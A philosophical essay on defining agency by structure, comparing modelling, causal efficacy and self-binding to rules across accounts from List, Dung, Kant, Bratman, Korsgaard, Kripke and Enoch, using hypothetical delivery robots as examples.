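# Defining agency by structure: modelling, action and self-binding to rules, compared with embodied accounts

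## What a structural definition of agency says

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* opens by defining an agent, roughly, as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. This definition explains little by itself because it leaves "act" undefined, but it points to a familiar contrast. When a gust of wind knocks a man to the ground and he gets up again, the fall happens to him, but getting up is something he does. Ferrero uses this example in *An Introduction to the Philosophy of Agency* and argues that people must distinguish doings from mere happenings to deal with events sensibly. People can sensibly ask what a chasing dog is after, but not what a ball in flight is after. They can also demand that a human pursuer justify the chase.

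Short definitions of agency tend to be too broad. If agency is the power to make things happen, then the sun is an agent whenever someone gets sunburn, and so is the vinegar that curdles milk (both examples are Ferrero's). Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe agency as a capacity to act upon the world and upon or with other agents. This includes the social side of agency, but it still relies on the word "act". The artificial intelligence textbook chapter *Agents and Environments* uses a broad definition, in which an agent is something that acts in an environment, and its examples range from a person and a dog to a lamp. That breadth is harmless for an engineer, but a definition that includes lamps doesn't distinguish getting up from falling down.

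One stricter option is a structural definition, which picks out agents by their organisation, whatever they are made of and whether or not they are alive. It is based on functionalism, the view that a state counts as a belief or a goal because of the job it does in a system, so different materials can do the same job. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) distinguishes three kinds of "hardware" that can support agency: biological in humans and other animals, electronic in robots, and social in organised groups such as firms.

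### Three conditions and their readings

One structural definition of agency has three conditions: epistemic access (modelling), causal efficacy (action) and prescriptive coherence (self-binding to rules). Philosophers have defended these ideas separately, but no author seems to have published all three as one definition. Each condition has a weak reading that many things satisfy and a strong reading that few do, so two people can accept all three and still disagree in nearly every case about whether something is an agent.

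Epistemic access means having internal states that carry information about the surroundings, can be wrong, and guide what the system does. On the weak reading, nothing more is necessary, so an automatic door qualifies. Its sensor state indicates that someone is approaching, a blowing leaf can trigger it in error, and the door opens in either case. Correlation alone is not enough, so tree rings do not qualify, because they carry information about past rainfall but cannot be wrong about it.

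On the strong reading the system has a model and uses it to compare acts it might perform. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, draws the relevant distinction between goal-directed and habitual control. A system under goal-directed control represents separately how acts lead to outcomes and how valuable those outcomes are. It can then work out an expected value for each possible act $a$, summing over the outcomes $o$,

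$$EV(a)=\sum_{o} P(o\mid a)\,V(o)$$

and select the act with the highest value. A system under habitual control only stores a value for each act in each situation, learned from how well that act has paid in the past. Suppose both have learned to turn left for food, both know of poorer food on the right, and both then learn, away from the maze, that the food on the left has spoiled. The goal-directed system lowers $V$ for that outcome and turns right on the next run. The habitual one keeps turning left until enough bad meals have worn its stored value down.

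Causal efficacy means that the outcome would have been different if the system's own states had been different. On the weak reading, any effect of those states is enough. The strong reading requires the system to have control of its own, meaning that it steers towards a result, compensates for interference, and does not depend on someone else to steer. This control does not require effort. Ferrero points out that an agent may let the wind fill the sails and do nothing for long stretches, so long as she monitors the course and is ready to correct it. The counterfactual definition fits this case because the boat would have gone elsewhere if she had judged the course to be wrong.

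Prescriptive coherence means holding oneself to rules, using them to choose and correct conduct, and keeping them consistent with one another over time. On the weak reading it is enough that behaviour fits a rule. A planet's path fits Kepler's laws, and nobody supposes that the planet would count a deviation as a mistake. On the strong reading the system treats the rule as a standard for its own conduct, so that a breach is an error to correct. (How anything can bind itself to a rule that it could also drop is a separate problem.)

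The closest precedent for the strong reading is Michael Bratman's idea of "self-governing policies". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bratman holds that people adopt these policies about which of their desires should count as reasons when they deliberate. The policies support the agent's identity across time, and the agent can re-examine and revise them. Harry Frankfurt had earlier said that persons differ from other agents in having second-order desires, or desires about which desires to be moved by. David Velleman looked instead for a motive that an agent could never disown, and proposed the desire to act in accordance with reasons. All three were asking what makes a motive the agent's own, which is a narrower question than what makes something an agent.

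Rules are also directive states, which shape what a system does, rather than descriptive states, which describe what the world is like. Ward (2026) draws this distinction in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* and observes that philosophers working on representation have concentrated on descriptive states. This may partly explain why the literature on epistemic access is much more developed than the literature on self-binding.

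### Taking the conditions away

A system that met the other conditions but lacked causal efficacy would be something like a weather-forecasting program whose output nobody reads. Its model of the atmosphere may be excellent, but it acts on nothing. It can be wrong, and it may even check its forecasts against a standard and correct them. One could reply that reasoning is itself a kind of doing, and Ferrero does allow that directing one's attention or forming a belief looks active. To avoid this objection, the program should also have no control over its own computing, so that it runs the same calculation in the same order every night.

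If people read the forecast and a city evacuates because of it, the program's states affect what happens, so the program satisfies the weak reading. A patient with locked-in syndrome, who can move only the eyes and spells out instructions to a nurse, also affects the world through other people. Dung defines efficacy as affecting the world without anyone else's mediation, and accepts that such a patient lacks efficacy, though still an agent. That seems to put the line in the wrong place, because the patient controls the result and the program doesn't. The patient spells the sentence again if the nurse misunderstands, whereas the program does nothing if the city misreads the forecast and stays put. The strong reading is better because it requires this control.

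A storm is the opposite case. It has large effects that depend on its internal state, since a storm with a higher central pressure would have done less damage. It also conforms to rules, the laws of physics. On the weak readings, then, a storm meets the conditions of causal efficacy and prescriptive coherence, and only epistemic access excludes it. The pressure inside a storm varies with the temperature of the sea beneath it, but no state of the storm can be an error about the sea. The storm fails the epistemic access condition only because that condition includes the possibility of error.

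Prescriptive coherence is harder to test this way. A delivery robot might have a good map and two drives, one to recharge and one to deliver, and always follow whichever is stronger at the moment. Halfway to the charger, the drive to deliver becomes stronger, so the robot turns around, and halfway to the customer, the drive to recharge becomes stronger, so it turns around again. Its battery runs out in the corridor, even though at every moment it had correctly calculated how to satisfy the stronger drive.

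Shea, in *Representation and Agency*, calls behaviour of this sort self-undermining. Shea's example is a guest at a buffet who wants to eat but also wants to keep the good opinion of friends, and so needs a fairly stable way of weighing the two motives. Without some mechanism for that, a system is worse at achieving any goal, however good it is at working out means. Shea adds that the danger is greater for more sophisticated systems, because a system with more ways of choosing and controlling its behaviour has more ways of undoing with one act what it aimed at with another.

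This is a good argument for consistency, but not for rules. A fixed exchange rate between battery charge and parcels would stop the robot's dithering, yet the robot still wouldn't be holding itself to anything. Even the dithering robot satisfies most published definitions of an agent. Frankfurt would have called a creature that never reflects on its motives an agent but not a person. Alfred Mele, defending the standard theory of action against Velleman, similarly distinguishes explaining intentional action from explaining its more refined forms, such as self-controlled or autonomous action. So the removal test supports some coherence as a condition on agency in general. It shows at most that an agent without self-binding is a simpler sort of agent, and anyone who wants the strong reading as a requirement on all agents needs a further argument.

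### The nearest published definitions

List's definition comes closest in form. Under this definition, an intentional agent has representational states that function as beliefs, motivational states that function as desires or goals, and the ability to act on its surroundings based on them. For example, List believes there is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes there.

Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, try to define agency without appealing to mental states. Their guidelines are interactivity (a stimulus changes the system's state), autonomy (the state can also change without a stimulus) and adaptability (the system can change the rules by which its state changes). Whether a system meets them depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features that an observer has chosen to track. For example, a program that learns to play noughts and crosses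 counts as adaptable for an observer who sees only its moves, because its way of playing changes over time. It does not count as adaptable for an observer who also sees the learning algorithm and treats the learned values as part of the state, because the rules then stay the same.

Dung describes agency along five dimensions. Minimal goal-directedness requires that ascribing goals to a system helps to predict or understand it, which is true of a chess program but not of a pocket calculator. Autonomy is the ability to start behaving without someone's intervention and, at higher levels, to learn more than a designer put in. Efficacy is the ability to affect the world without assistance. Planning begins when a system has learned to be sensitive to instrumental value, so that it brings about one state because that state leads to another. Intentionality means acting for reasons. Dung proposes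 that a system has it if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons as reasons and endorse or revise them, but leaves open whether these conditions are also necessary.

Davoody Beni (2026), in *Agency as a functional kind*, reduces the list to one item, the ability to make counterfactual models of the outcomes of one's own actions. Davoody Beni treats this ability as the essential, or "super-explanatory", property of agents as a kind. Davoody Beni draws on computational neuroscience and intends the definition to cover both natural and artificial agents.

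| | Epistemic access | Causal efficacy | Prescriptive coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| List | Representational states | Capacity to interact on the basis of beliefs and goals | Not in the definition |
| Floridi and Sanders | Interactivity, with no requirement that a state can be wrong | Autonomy covers self-started change of state; outward effect is not spelled out | Not in the definition |
| Dung | Goal-directed control, planning, beliefs | Efficacy and autonomy | Reflection on reasons comes nearest |
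| Davoody Beni | The strong reading, as the essential property | Presupposed by "its actions" | Not part of the essential property |

The last column has little in it, and two of its entries need qualification. Floridi and Sanders's "transition rules" describe how a system changes and are not standards it could fail to meet. They also treat morality as a threshold on the observable features of a system. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if some action violates it. An agent can stay within such a threshold without representing it, so the threshold tests only for conformity. List mentions normative reasoning, but as something adult humans have in addition to agency, and treats moral agency as a more demanding status than agency. List does say that groups and AI systems need to satisfy certain rationality conditions as wholes to function well, which is close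 to Shea's consistency.

Computer scientists have mostly left out this requirement too. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, collect seven influential definitions of an AI agent published between 1995 and 2024. Sensing, planning, acting and pursuing goals recur in them, but none mentions holding oneself to a rule. The closest is a 2023 definition on which an agentic system's actions "consistently contribute" to its goals over an extended period. *Agency from a causal perspective*, an Alignment Forum post, does discuss coherence and proposes a way to measure it. The post defines a system's goal as the changes in its circumstances to which it adapts, and its coherence as how similar that goal is from one decision to the next. It adds that more intelligence does not necessarily bring more coherence. Shea concludes that accounts of AI agency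 have largely overlooked the requirement.

The three-part formulation of epistemic access, causal efficacy and prescriptive coherence also lacks the separate condition for motivation that List includes. This is a gap because, although some rules set a goal ("deliver every parcel by noon"), many only forbid, and a system whose rules were all prohibitions could follow them all by doing nothing. Such a system is a strange candidate for an agent. The simplest repair is to read prescriptive coherence as covering goals as well as prohibitions.

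### The standard theory and the embodied view

The most widely held account of agency in analytic philosophy is the standard theory of action, which goes back to Donald Davidson's work of the 1960s. On this theory, behaviour is intentional action when the agent's beliefs, desires or intentions cause it in the right way, and other actions derive from intentional ones. If someone intentionally turns on the light and thereby unintentionally alerts a burglar, alerting the burglar still counts as something the person did, because it was the same event under another description, or because an intentional action generated it. The words "in the right way" exclude causal flukes, but spelling them out has proved hard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises the theory as the view that a being can act intentionally if and only if it has the right functional organisation. The standard theory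 is therefore a structural definition too, with belief as epistemic access, causation by mental states as causal efficacy, and no rule condition. It is usually weakest on simpler forms of agency. Pacherie (2026), in *Agency*, argues that philosophers who start from human intentional action struggle to say anything positive about more elementary forms, and Davidson himself denied that creatures without language have beliefs and desires.

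Organisation also matters on the embodied view, but it must be the organisation of a body and, in the strongest version of the view, a living body. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) summarises the enactivist form of this view, which grounds agency in how living things maintain themselves. On this account, an agent distinguishes itself from its surroundings, has norms set by its own survival, and actively regulates its exchanges with the environment. A bacterium that swims away from poison is therefore clearly an agent, but a chess program is not, however many moves ahead it calculates. Structural and embodied accounts agree that an agent must have standards by which its conduct can go wrong, but disagree about where those standards come from. Enactivists hold that they must come from what the system needs to survive, and that merely representing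 a rule is not enough.

### Realism and instrumentalism

Two chess programs could make exactly the same moves, one by searching ahead with a model of the board and the other by looking up each position in an impossibly large table. They are equally agents if agency depends only on behaviour, but they may not be if it also depends on how the behaviour is produced. The dispute over this question affects all the definitions above.

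Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett count anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" as an intentional system. Taking that stance means predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and goals. A volcano doesn't qualify, because physics predicts it better. *A Taxonomy of Agents From The Intentional Stance* (Hallgren, 2026) gives a recent version of this view, in which attributing memory or a theory of mind to a system is a form of compression, a shorter description that people choose for its predictive power in a given context. Realists such as List answer that successful prediction is only evidence of agency. For List, being an agent means satisfying the three conditions, and being interpretable as an agent merely indicates that a system satisfies them.

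Shea draws a consequence that bears directly on prescriptive coherence. Realists who ascribe representations one at a time have to add coherence as a separate requirement, because a system might have real representations of a dozen goals with no unity among them. Instrumentalists do not have to add it, because they could not predict a system's behaviour by ascribing goals to it unless that behaviour showed a stable pattern.

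A definition built on these three conditions leans towards realism, at least in its strong readings. Whether a system uses a model or a table, and whether it follows a rule or happens to fit one, are facts about its internal workings that behaviour may not settle. A realist therefore has to locate the relevant internal states. *Pluralistic Attitude-Explanation and the Mechanisms of Intentional Action* raises this problem for the standard theory, which needs beliefs, desires and intentions to be real causes, but it is far from obvious where to locate them in current scientific models of decision-making. If that is true of human beings, a realist cannot demand that an artificial system's beliefs be easier to locate.

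### Agency as a matter of degree

Most of the conditions so far come in degrees, and several authors conclude that "is it an agent?" is often the wrong question. Dung represents a system as a point in a space with five axes. One system clearly has more agency than another only if it is at least as high on every axis and higher on some, and many pairs cannot be ranked this way. For example, a bacterium moves and changes its physical surroundings without help, while a game-playing program in a virtual world plans better but affects nothing outside the game. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel use four dimensions (autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality) to profile particular systems, including the Go program AlphaGo and Waymo's driverless car. They do not require humanlike mental states. They note that a robot can cross a room without beliefs about the room that resemble a person's.

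Treating agency as a matter of degree does not settle whether something that scores zero on one dimension can still be an agent. Dung's locked-in patient scores zero on efficacy and is still an agent, so a high score on another dimension can make up for it. If modelling, action and self-binding to rules are each necessary, a high score on one cannot make up for the absence of another. The forecasting program whose output no one reads does not become an agent when its model of the atmosphere improves. Someone who accepts both degrees and necessary conditions has to set a minimum for each condition, and the choice between weak and strong readings is largely a choice of where to set it.

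Ferrero also asks whether richer kinds of agency are additive or transformative. They might be additive, so that a more complex agent has everything a simpler one has plus some further capacities, or transformative, so that the new capacities change how the old ones work. It is somewhat plausible that self-binding is transformative, because a system that holds itself to a rule has to model its own possible breaches as well as the world, and control its impulses as well as its limbs. If so, an account of modelling and control drawn from systems without rules may not apply to systems that have them, whereas on the additive view one could study modelling and control first and add the rules later.

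## What it takes for a system to bind itself to a rule

A hospital delivery robot is subject to the rule "do not enter the ward at night", and every morning its log shows that it stayed out. At least four arrangements inside the robot would produce that record, but the robot holds itself to the rule in only some of them. People who agree that agents need prescriptive coherence may still have different arrangements in mind.

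### Four ways of staying out of the ward

The least demanding relation to a rule is conformity, which requires only that behaviour fit the rule. Suppose a delivery robot is supposed to stay out of a hospital ward after ten in the evening, and it does so only because nobody there orders anything that late. Nothing in the robot encodes the rule, so it will go in the first night a nurse orders a blanket. Kant gives a human case in *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals*. A person may tell the truth because a lie would probably cause trouble later. This conforms to the duty of truthfulness but depends on a calculation of consequences, and Kant concedes that deserting a maxim of prudence "can sometimes be very advantageous". Someone who is truthful from duty doesn't need to work out the effects first.

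Adherence begins when the robot stays out because of the rule. Engineers might store a line in its memory that removes the ward from its map of permitted areas between ten and six. To find out whether the line does any work, they can delete it, change nothing else, and see whether the robot goes in. This is the counterfactual test for causal efficacy, applied to a single state. (They should unlock the ward door first. A robot with both a stored rule and a locked door stays out whether or not they delete the rule.)

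Kant wrote that everything in nature works in accordance with laws, but that only a rational being can act "in accordance with the representation of laws". The robot with the stored line meets a minimal reading of this, since it contains a representation of a rule and the representation steers it, but Kant also held that deriving actions from laws takes reason. He tied "ought" to the possibility of failure, since an imperative applies to a will that may not do what it recognises as good. A perfectly good will, such as God's, would stand under the same laws, but "ought" would be out of place because such a will already agrees with them. Never breaking a rule is therefore poor evidence of self-binding, and a robot whose map omits the ward is also unlikely to go in, even though it follows no rule against entering. Fleig-Goldstein (2026) similarly argues in *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative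 Commitments, and Responsible AI* that conformity cannot be necessary for responsibility, because people hold one another responsible for breaches.

Suppose the robot follows a nurse through the swing doors at ten past two because its route planner treats a person walking ahead as a sign of a clear path. If the robot merely adheres to its stored rule, the rule has already failed to keep it out and does nothing further. A robot capable of self-correction compares its position with the rule, detects the breach and leaves. It also changes whatever led it in, for instance by no longer following people through that door after ten. This change matters more than leaving, which only ends one breach.

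The philosopher Akeel Bilgrami, whom Fleig-Goldstein follows here, holds that someone with a commitment must be ready to criticise themselves, or to accept criticism, when they fall short, and to try to do better. A commitment therefore takes more than a disposition to behave in a certain way, or a disposition to acquire such a disposition. A person may be prone to become a compulsive social media user without thinking that they ought to be one.

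Outward signs of self-criticism don't prove that a system knows it broke a rule. Fleig-Goldstein cites research by Horowitz suggesting that a dog's guilty look, which many owners take as such proof, is better understood as appeasement, because dogs also show it when they have done nothing wrong but expect a scolding. Similarly, a robot that played a recorded apology whenever somebody shouted at it would be responding to the shouting, whether or not it had broken a rule.

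The most demanding arrangement is assessment. Suppose a surgeon on the ward orders blood at three in the morning, and the robot also has the rule "take emergency supplies straight to whoever ordered them". A robot that can only correct itself will register a breach whether it goes in or stays out. If it responds to each breach by reversing, it will shuttle back and forth in the doorway. Engineers could prevent this with a list of priorities, but only for conflicts they had foreseen. For other conflicts, the robot would have to represent what each rule is for (the patients' sleep, say, and one patient's survival), weigh what is at stake, and choose an action, such as handing the blood to a nurse at the door. It would also have to treat the next night's order the same way unless something relevant had changed.

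The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard uses "normative self-government" for the corresponding human capacity to ask whether the potential grounds of our beliefs and actions are good reasons, and to regulate ourselves by the answer. Butterfill (2001), in *Two Kinds of Purposive Action*, argues that acting without awareness of reasons and acting because one is aware of reasons need different models of explanation. If so, assessment differs in kind from self-correction. A robot can correct a breach by comparing two stored values, but to judge that an exception is justified, it must represent something as a reason for the exception.

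### How firmly a system holds a rule

Fleig-Goldstein proposes a way to measure how much pressure a commitment survives, which these arrangements do not specify. The measure does not require anyone to find beliefs or intentions inside the system. It starts from the idea of a resource-rational strategy, which does as well at a given goal, in a given environment, as any strategy open to a system with the same limits on resources such as memory or time. A system has a "meta-reflective capacity" towards a goal if it remains resource-rational when somebody changes those limits. For example, it makes good use of extra memory and finds another method when memory runs short. Fleig-Goldstein claims that this capacity is necessary and sufficient for having a normative commitment, but takes no position on whether the two are the same thing.

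On Fleig-Goldstein's account, steady performance counts as self-binding only if the system had to change what it was doing to maintain it. Prohibitions look like an awkward case, because a robot bolted to the basement floor will keep out of the ward whatever anyone does to it. The account excludes this robot because nothing that happens in the basement makes staying out any harder.

The measure of strength works as follows. Let $B(S)$ be the set of constraints under which system $S$ no longer does the best it can by the rule. Then $S$ has a stronger commitment than $T$ exactly when

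$$B(S)\subsetneq B(T)$$

A robot that fails to follow a rule only when dirt covers its camera is more strongly committed to it than one that also fails when a delivery is running late. A robot that fails only when its clock drifts cannot be ranked against the first, since neither robot's set of failure conditions contains the other's. Strength of commitment is therefore a partial order, similar to Dung's comparison of agents across several dimensions.

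The account is strongest when it separates a breach of a rule from an exception to it. Fleig-Goldstein imagines two vegans who would both eat meat if they were starving on a desert island. The first would think it wrong, while the second follows a norm that allows eating meat to survive. With more self-control or stronger motivation, the first might hold out, but the second would still eat meat because doing so never broke their norm. The same test works on two robots that both carry blood into the ward at three in the morning. In one, an urgency signal overrode the rule, so improving its control system will keep it out next time. The other robot's version of the rule includes an exception for emergencies, so the same improvement will not change what it does.

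This proposal seems too generous as an account of self-binding, though. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a system can have a normative commitment to any end, including winning at chess. A chess program that adapts well when engineers cut its memory pursues winning robustly, but it need not treat a lost game as a failure to meet a standard. Meta-reflection measures how robustly a system pursues an end, so it could be very high in a system that has one fixed goal and many ways of reaching it, but no standards.

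### Why an agent would need rules

In Michael Bratman's theory of planning, people bind themselves by settling some matters in advance, because their time and attention are limited, and then treating those matters as settled. *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) describes intentions as stable commitments that form partial plans, whose details people fill in later. Intentions are subject to norms that do not apply to desires. A person can rationally want both to spend Sunday at home and to spend it at the seaside, but cannot rationally intend both, because a person's intentions must be jointly achievable given what the person believes. Rationality also requires people to settle in time on the means to what they intend, so someone who intends to reach the coast by noon must decide how to get there early enough to do so.

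Stability helps with an old puzzle about self-binding. If an agent can release itself from a rule whenever it likes, the rule does not seem to bind it, but if it cannot release itself, something else is doing the binding. On Bratman's account, an agent can reconsider a plan, but its decision to reconsider is open to criticism. Reconsidering makes sense when something relevant has changed, but little sense when the plan has merely become inconvenient. An agent can therefore be bound by a rule it is able to drop, provided it drops rules only for the right sort of reasons. A robot that suspended the no-entry rule during a fire could still have that rule, but not if it suspended the rule whenever obedience delayed it by three minutes.

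Bratman's argument explains why self-binding is useful to agents who have limited time and must coordinate their own actions from one day to the next. An agent that could instantly work out the best act at every moment would have much less use for plans, so the argument does not show that every agent needs them.

Shea (2025), in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, argues that realist accounts of agency should require mechanisms for the stable weighing of goals, a broader requirement than having plans. The robot dithering between charger and customer lacked such mechanisms. Shea notes that biologists already assume this kind of unity when they treat an organism as if it were a rational agent to explain its evolved traits. Unity comes in degrees, and Shea regards substantial incoherence as normal in human action. A system becomes more of an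 agent as its mechanisms for consistency become more sophisticated, and engineers could build these into its architecture or produce them through training. But a fixed exchange rate between goals would be one such mechanism, so unity does not require rules in particular.

Korsgaard tries to derive rules for action from the unity of the person. *Self-Constitution in the Ethics of Plato and Kant* (Korsgaard 2008, first published in 1999) starts from the difference between an action and an event. On Hume's "Combat Model", reason and passion are separate forces that struggle for control, and the winning force produces what the person does. Korsgaard objects that this does not make the result the person's own act, since it comes from something at work in the person. On the "Constitutional Model", which Korsgaard finds in Plato and Kant, reason and passion have different jobs, like offices in a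 city with a constitution. An action belongs to the person because it comes from the constitution, and so from the person as a whole. Acting well then consists in choosing in the way that unifies the person, and the standard for action comes from the nature of action itself.

Korsgaard (2019), in *Constitutivism and the virtues*, describes agency in terms close to the structural definition. To be an agent is to be "autonomously efficacious". Efficacy gives rise to the hypothetical imperative, which requires people to take the means to their ends. Autonomy gives rise to the categorical imperative, which requires them to act only on principles they could will as universal laws. On this view, causal efficacy and prescriptive coherence are two aspects of one capacity, and a system could not fully have the first without the second.

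The argument works against the dithering robot, but less well against the same robot with a fixed exchange rate between battery charge and parcels. That robot's conduct does come from the whole system, since every choice reflects both drives. In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard adds an argument against what she calls particularistic willing, which is acting on a reason that applies to one occasion and has no bearing on any other. Nothing would then separate the agent from the impulse of the moment, so an agent has to act on something general. But the exchange rate is general too. The robot never takes the exchange rate as its own standard, and Korsgaard's argument needs a further premise to show that every agent must do that. The premise is plausible for a person deliberating about what to do, but whether it holds for a dog or a robot is the point in dispute.

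Critics have also worried that the argument leaves no room for bad actions. If only conduct that fits the principle counts as mine, then conduct that breaks it is not mine, and nobody can be criticised for it. This would rule out self-correction, because an agent must still be an agent while breaking a rule in order to correct itself. The usual reply is that an agent must be subject to the standard and broadly guided by it, but need not always meet it. Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, takes this view, holding that agency is lost only through a systematic failure to be guided by the requirements. Similarly, someone who makes one illegal move in chess is still playing chess, though badly, unless they ignore the rules throughout.

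### Which rule is the robot following?

So far it has seemed obvious which rule the robot has. Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a famous argument that it is not obvious at all. Suppose that someone has only ever added numbers smaller than 57. Kripke defines a deviant function, "quus", which agrees with addition on all of those sums:

$$x\oplus y=\begin{cases}x+y & \text{if } x<57 \text{ and } y<57\\ 5 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

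A person asked for 68 plus 57 says 125. A sceptic replies that by "plus" the person may always have meant quus, a function that agrees with addition on every sum they have done before but gives 5 for this one. The sceptic asks what fact about the person rules this out. Their past answers don't, because they fit both functions. A remembered instruction such as "count the two heaps together" doesn't either, because someone could interpret "count" in an equally deviant way.

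The hospital robot raises the same problem. If it has never carried more than forty kilograms at night, its record fits both "do not enter the ward at night" and "do not enter the ward at night unless carrying more than forty kilograms". Kripke thought that examining a machine, including its code, would not settle which rule it follows. A program on paper is a string of symbols that somebody has to interpret. What the physical machine would do in every possible case does not settle the rule either, because the machine is finite and sometimes breaks down. To set the breakdowns aside as malfunctions, one must already know which rule the machine was supposed to follow.

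The sceptical argument about rule-following was originally about people. If it shows that no robot follows a determinate rule, it shows the same about surgeons, so it can't be used to admit living agents and exclude artificial ones. The same doubt applies to representation, since a sceptic could equally ask whether the robot's map represents the corridor or represents it only until some future date. Anyone who accepts epistemic access as a condition of agency has already assumed that such questions have answers.

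Self-correction also narrows the set of rules the robot could be following. Suppose the robot enters at night with a fifty-kilogram load, registers a breach, leaves, and adjusts its planner. The rule with the weight exception now fits its conduct badly. A sceptic can correctly object that the robot's tendencies to correct itself are also finite and liable to malfunction, so corrections eliminate many deviant rules but not all of them. Still, telling a breach from compliance on the nights that actually occur probably requires nothing more.

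Kripke's own solution, which he found in Wittgenstein, gives up the search for a fact about the individual. People count someone as following a rule when the person's responses agree with those of a community that can check and correct them. If that is right, self-binding cannot be purely internal, and anyone who wants agency to depend only on what is inside the system needs a different answer to Kripke. Kripke allows that Robinson Crusoe, alone on his island, can follow rules, because other people can take him into their community and apply their own criteria to him. They could presumably do the same with a stranded robot. Kripke denies only that an individual considered without reference to any community can count as following a rule. A structural definition can accommodate this if it lets a community supply the tests for following a rule, while the system's own responses determine whether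 it passes them. Bilgrami's account of commitment already mentions accepting criticism from another person, and a robot that revised its conduct when the night nurse objected would give her some grounds, on Kripke's solution, for counting it as a rule-follower.

Another answer is that a state's content depends on its history, specifically on what it was selected or installed to do. On this view, the robot's rule forbids heavy loads as well as light ones because the engineers who installed it meant it to. But this explains the content by the engineers' purposes, which leads directly to the complaint that the rule was never the robot's own.

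### Rules that come from a designer

The objection is that the robot has not bound itself to the no-entry rule, because hospital engineers bound it by programming the rule in. Making the robot more sophisticated does not seem to answer this objection, since whatever it does with the rule, it does because of the engineers.

Where a rule came from is a separate question from what keeps it in force. Most people first learned not to steal from their parents, but nobody concludes that an honest adult is merely obeying them. What matters is why the rule still binds the adult, which may have little to do with how they learned it. Organisations likewise go on enforcing bylaws written by founders who died long ago. Kant also sets aside the question of origin in his account of respect for the moral law. He described the law as one that people lay upon themselves and yet recognise as necessary in itself,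 so authorship in his sense can't mean inventing the content.

An owner can train a dog not to take food from the table, and the dog's obedience often lapses once the punishment stops or the food improves. In that case the owner, rather than the dog, was keeping the rule in force. But Fleig-Goldstein points out that some dogs resist considerable temptation, and argues that this resistance counts as a limited commitment even if conditioning produced it. Fleig-Goldstein says the same of language models, which learn from human feedback but can sometimes stick to a correct sum when a user insists on a wrong one. On this view, dogs fail to be moral agents because their commitments are too weak, not because of how they acquired them.

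For the robot, the test is what would happen if the engineers withdrew. Suppose that the rule sits in a part of memory that only they can alter. Then the lock keeps it in force, even if the robot's other systems are very clever. Suppose instead that the robot can alter the rule, reviews it from time to time, and keeps it because patients still need to sleep. The engineers could then leave the building for good and the rule would stay in force for a reason that the robot itself represents. (The hospital may well prefer the first robot, but that is a question about what to build.)

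The fact that the engineers also wrote the procedure the robot uses to review its rules is not enough to rule out self-binding. One could object that this makes the robot's approval indirectly the engineers' own. But human standards of judgment also come from outside, through evolution and upbringing, and no one can choose their first standards by standards they do not yet have. If an outside origin were enough to rule out self-binding, nobody would ever have bound themselves to a rule.

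Reviewing a rule is still different from being built to approve it. An engineer could rig the procedure so that it always returned the verdict "keep". Varying the facts would reveal this. If the hospital turns the ward into a storeroom and the robot's review still ends in "keep the rule, for the sake of the patients' sleep", the review has no effect and the robot merely adheres to a stored rule. If the verdict changes when the reasons change, the review determines whether the robot keeps the rule. This is again a counterfactual test, and it does not depend on who wrote the procedure.

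Walden (2018), in *Nature, agency, and the nature of agency*, discusses Elijah Millgram's invented "Piltdown Men", who fail this test. They are born, identify their environment, load a suitable program from a library, and run it until they die. They fish by the sea and herd yaks in the mountains. Their programs could include plenty of self-correction, so a Piltdown fisherman might mend his net after losing a catch, but he will never ask whether to go on fishing. As Walden reads it, Kant's essay on the beginnings of human history describes the change that Piltdown Men never undergo. Instinct limits each animal to one way of life, while reason opens up indefinitely many, and the first human being to notice this "stood at the edge of an abyss". In these terms, what matters is whether a creature can question its first program, regardless of whether nature or an engineer supplied it.

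### Why be an agent at all?

David Enoch objects to the ambition behind Korsgaard's argument. Korsgaard is a constitutivist, someone who tries to derive the authority of norms from what it takes to be an agent. Constitutivists argue that if agents must act on certain principles to be agents at all, then no agent can sensibly ask why it should follow them. Enoch imagines a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but lacks whatever is constitutive of agency. If the shmagent is told that it cannot act without binding itself to principles, it can reply that it is happy to "shmact" instead, and ask why it should be an agent. Enoch compares this with chess. The rules of chess determine which moves are correct, but they give no one a reason to play, and a player in a collapsing building should abandon the game. If agency is like chess, then its norms bind only those who have some independent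 reason to be agents.

Ferrero answers that agency differs from chess in two respects. It has the widest jurisdiction of any activity, because playing chess, giving it up and taking up something else are all exercises of agency. It is also closed under reflection. Someone who pauses to consider whether to play chess has stopped playing for the moment, but someone who considers whether to be an agent is weighing reasons, and so is still exercising agency. People can choose to stop being agents, temporarily or permanently, but they make that choice as agents. Ferrero adds that closure does not guarantee a justification for agency, since an agent who reflects on it might fail to find one.

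Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, also defends constitutivism but thinks this talk of inescapability is a mistake. A man can leave his office only by first doing something in it, such as standing up, but that doesn't make the office inescapable. Silverstein instead separates the question of whether to remain an agent from the question of whether to become one. Agents face the first when, for example, soldiers consider jumping on a grenade or anyone considers taking a nap. That question makes sense, and an agent can use the norms of agency to answer it. Those norms keep their authority even when the answer is to stop being an agent. The second question would have to be asked by a shmagent. Silverstein argues that it is unintelligible, because only something that can act on reasons can have reasons, and a shmagent cannot act on reasons.

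This reply depends on the link between having reasons and being able to reason, which Enoch seems to reject and which Silverstein admits is controversial. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues more directly that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if there were no reason to be an agent.

Most of this dispute doesn't matter for a definition of agency. Enoch is willing to grant the constitutivist's account of what agents are, and denies only that it explains why anyone ought to do anything. Someone can accept prescriptive coherence as a condition on agency without saying whether it is good to be an agent, just as someone can define chess without saying whether anyone should play it.

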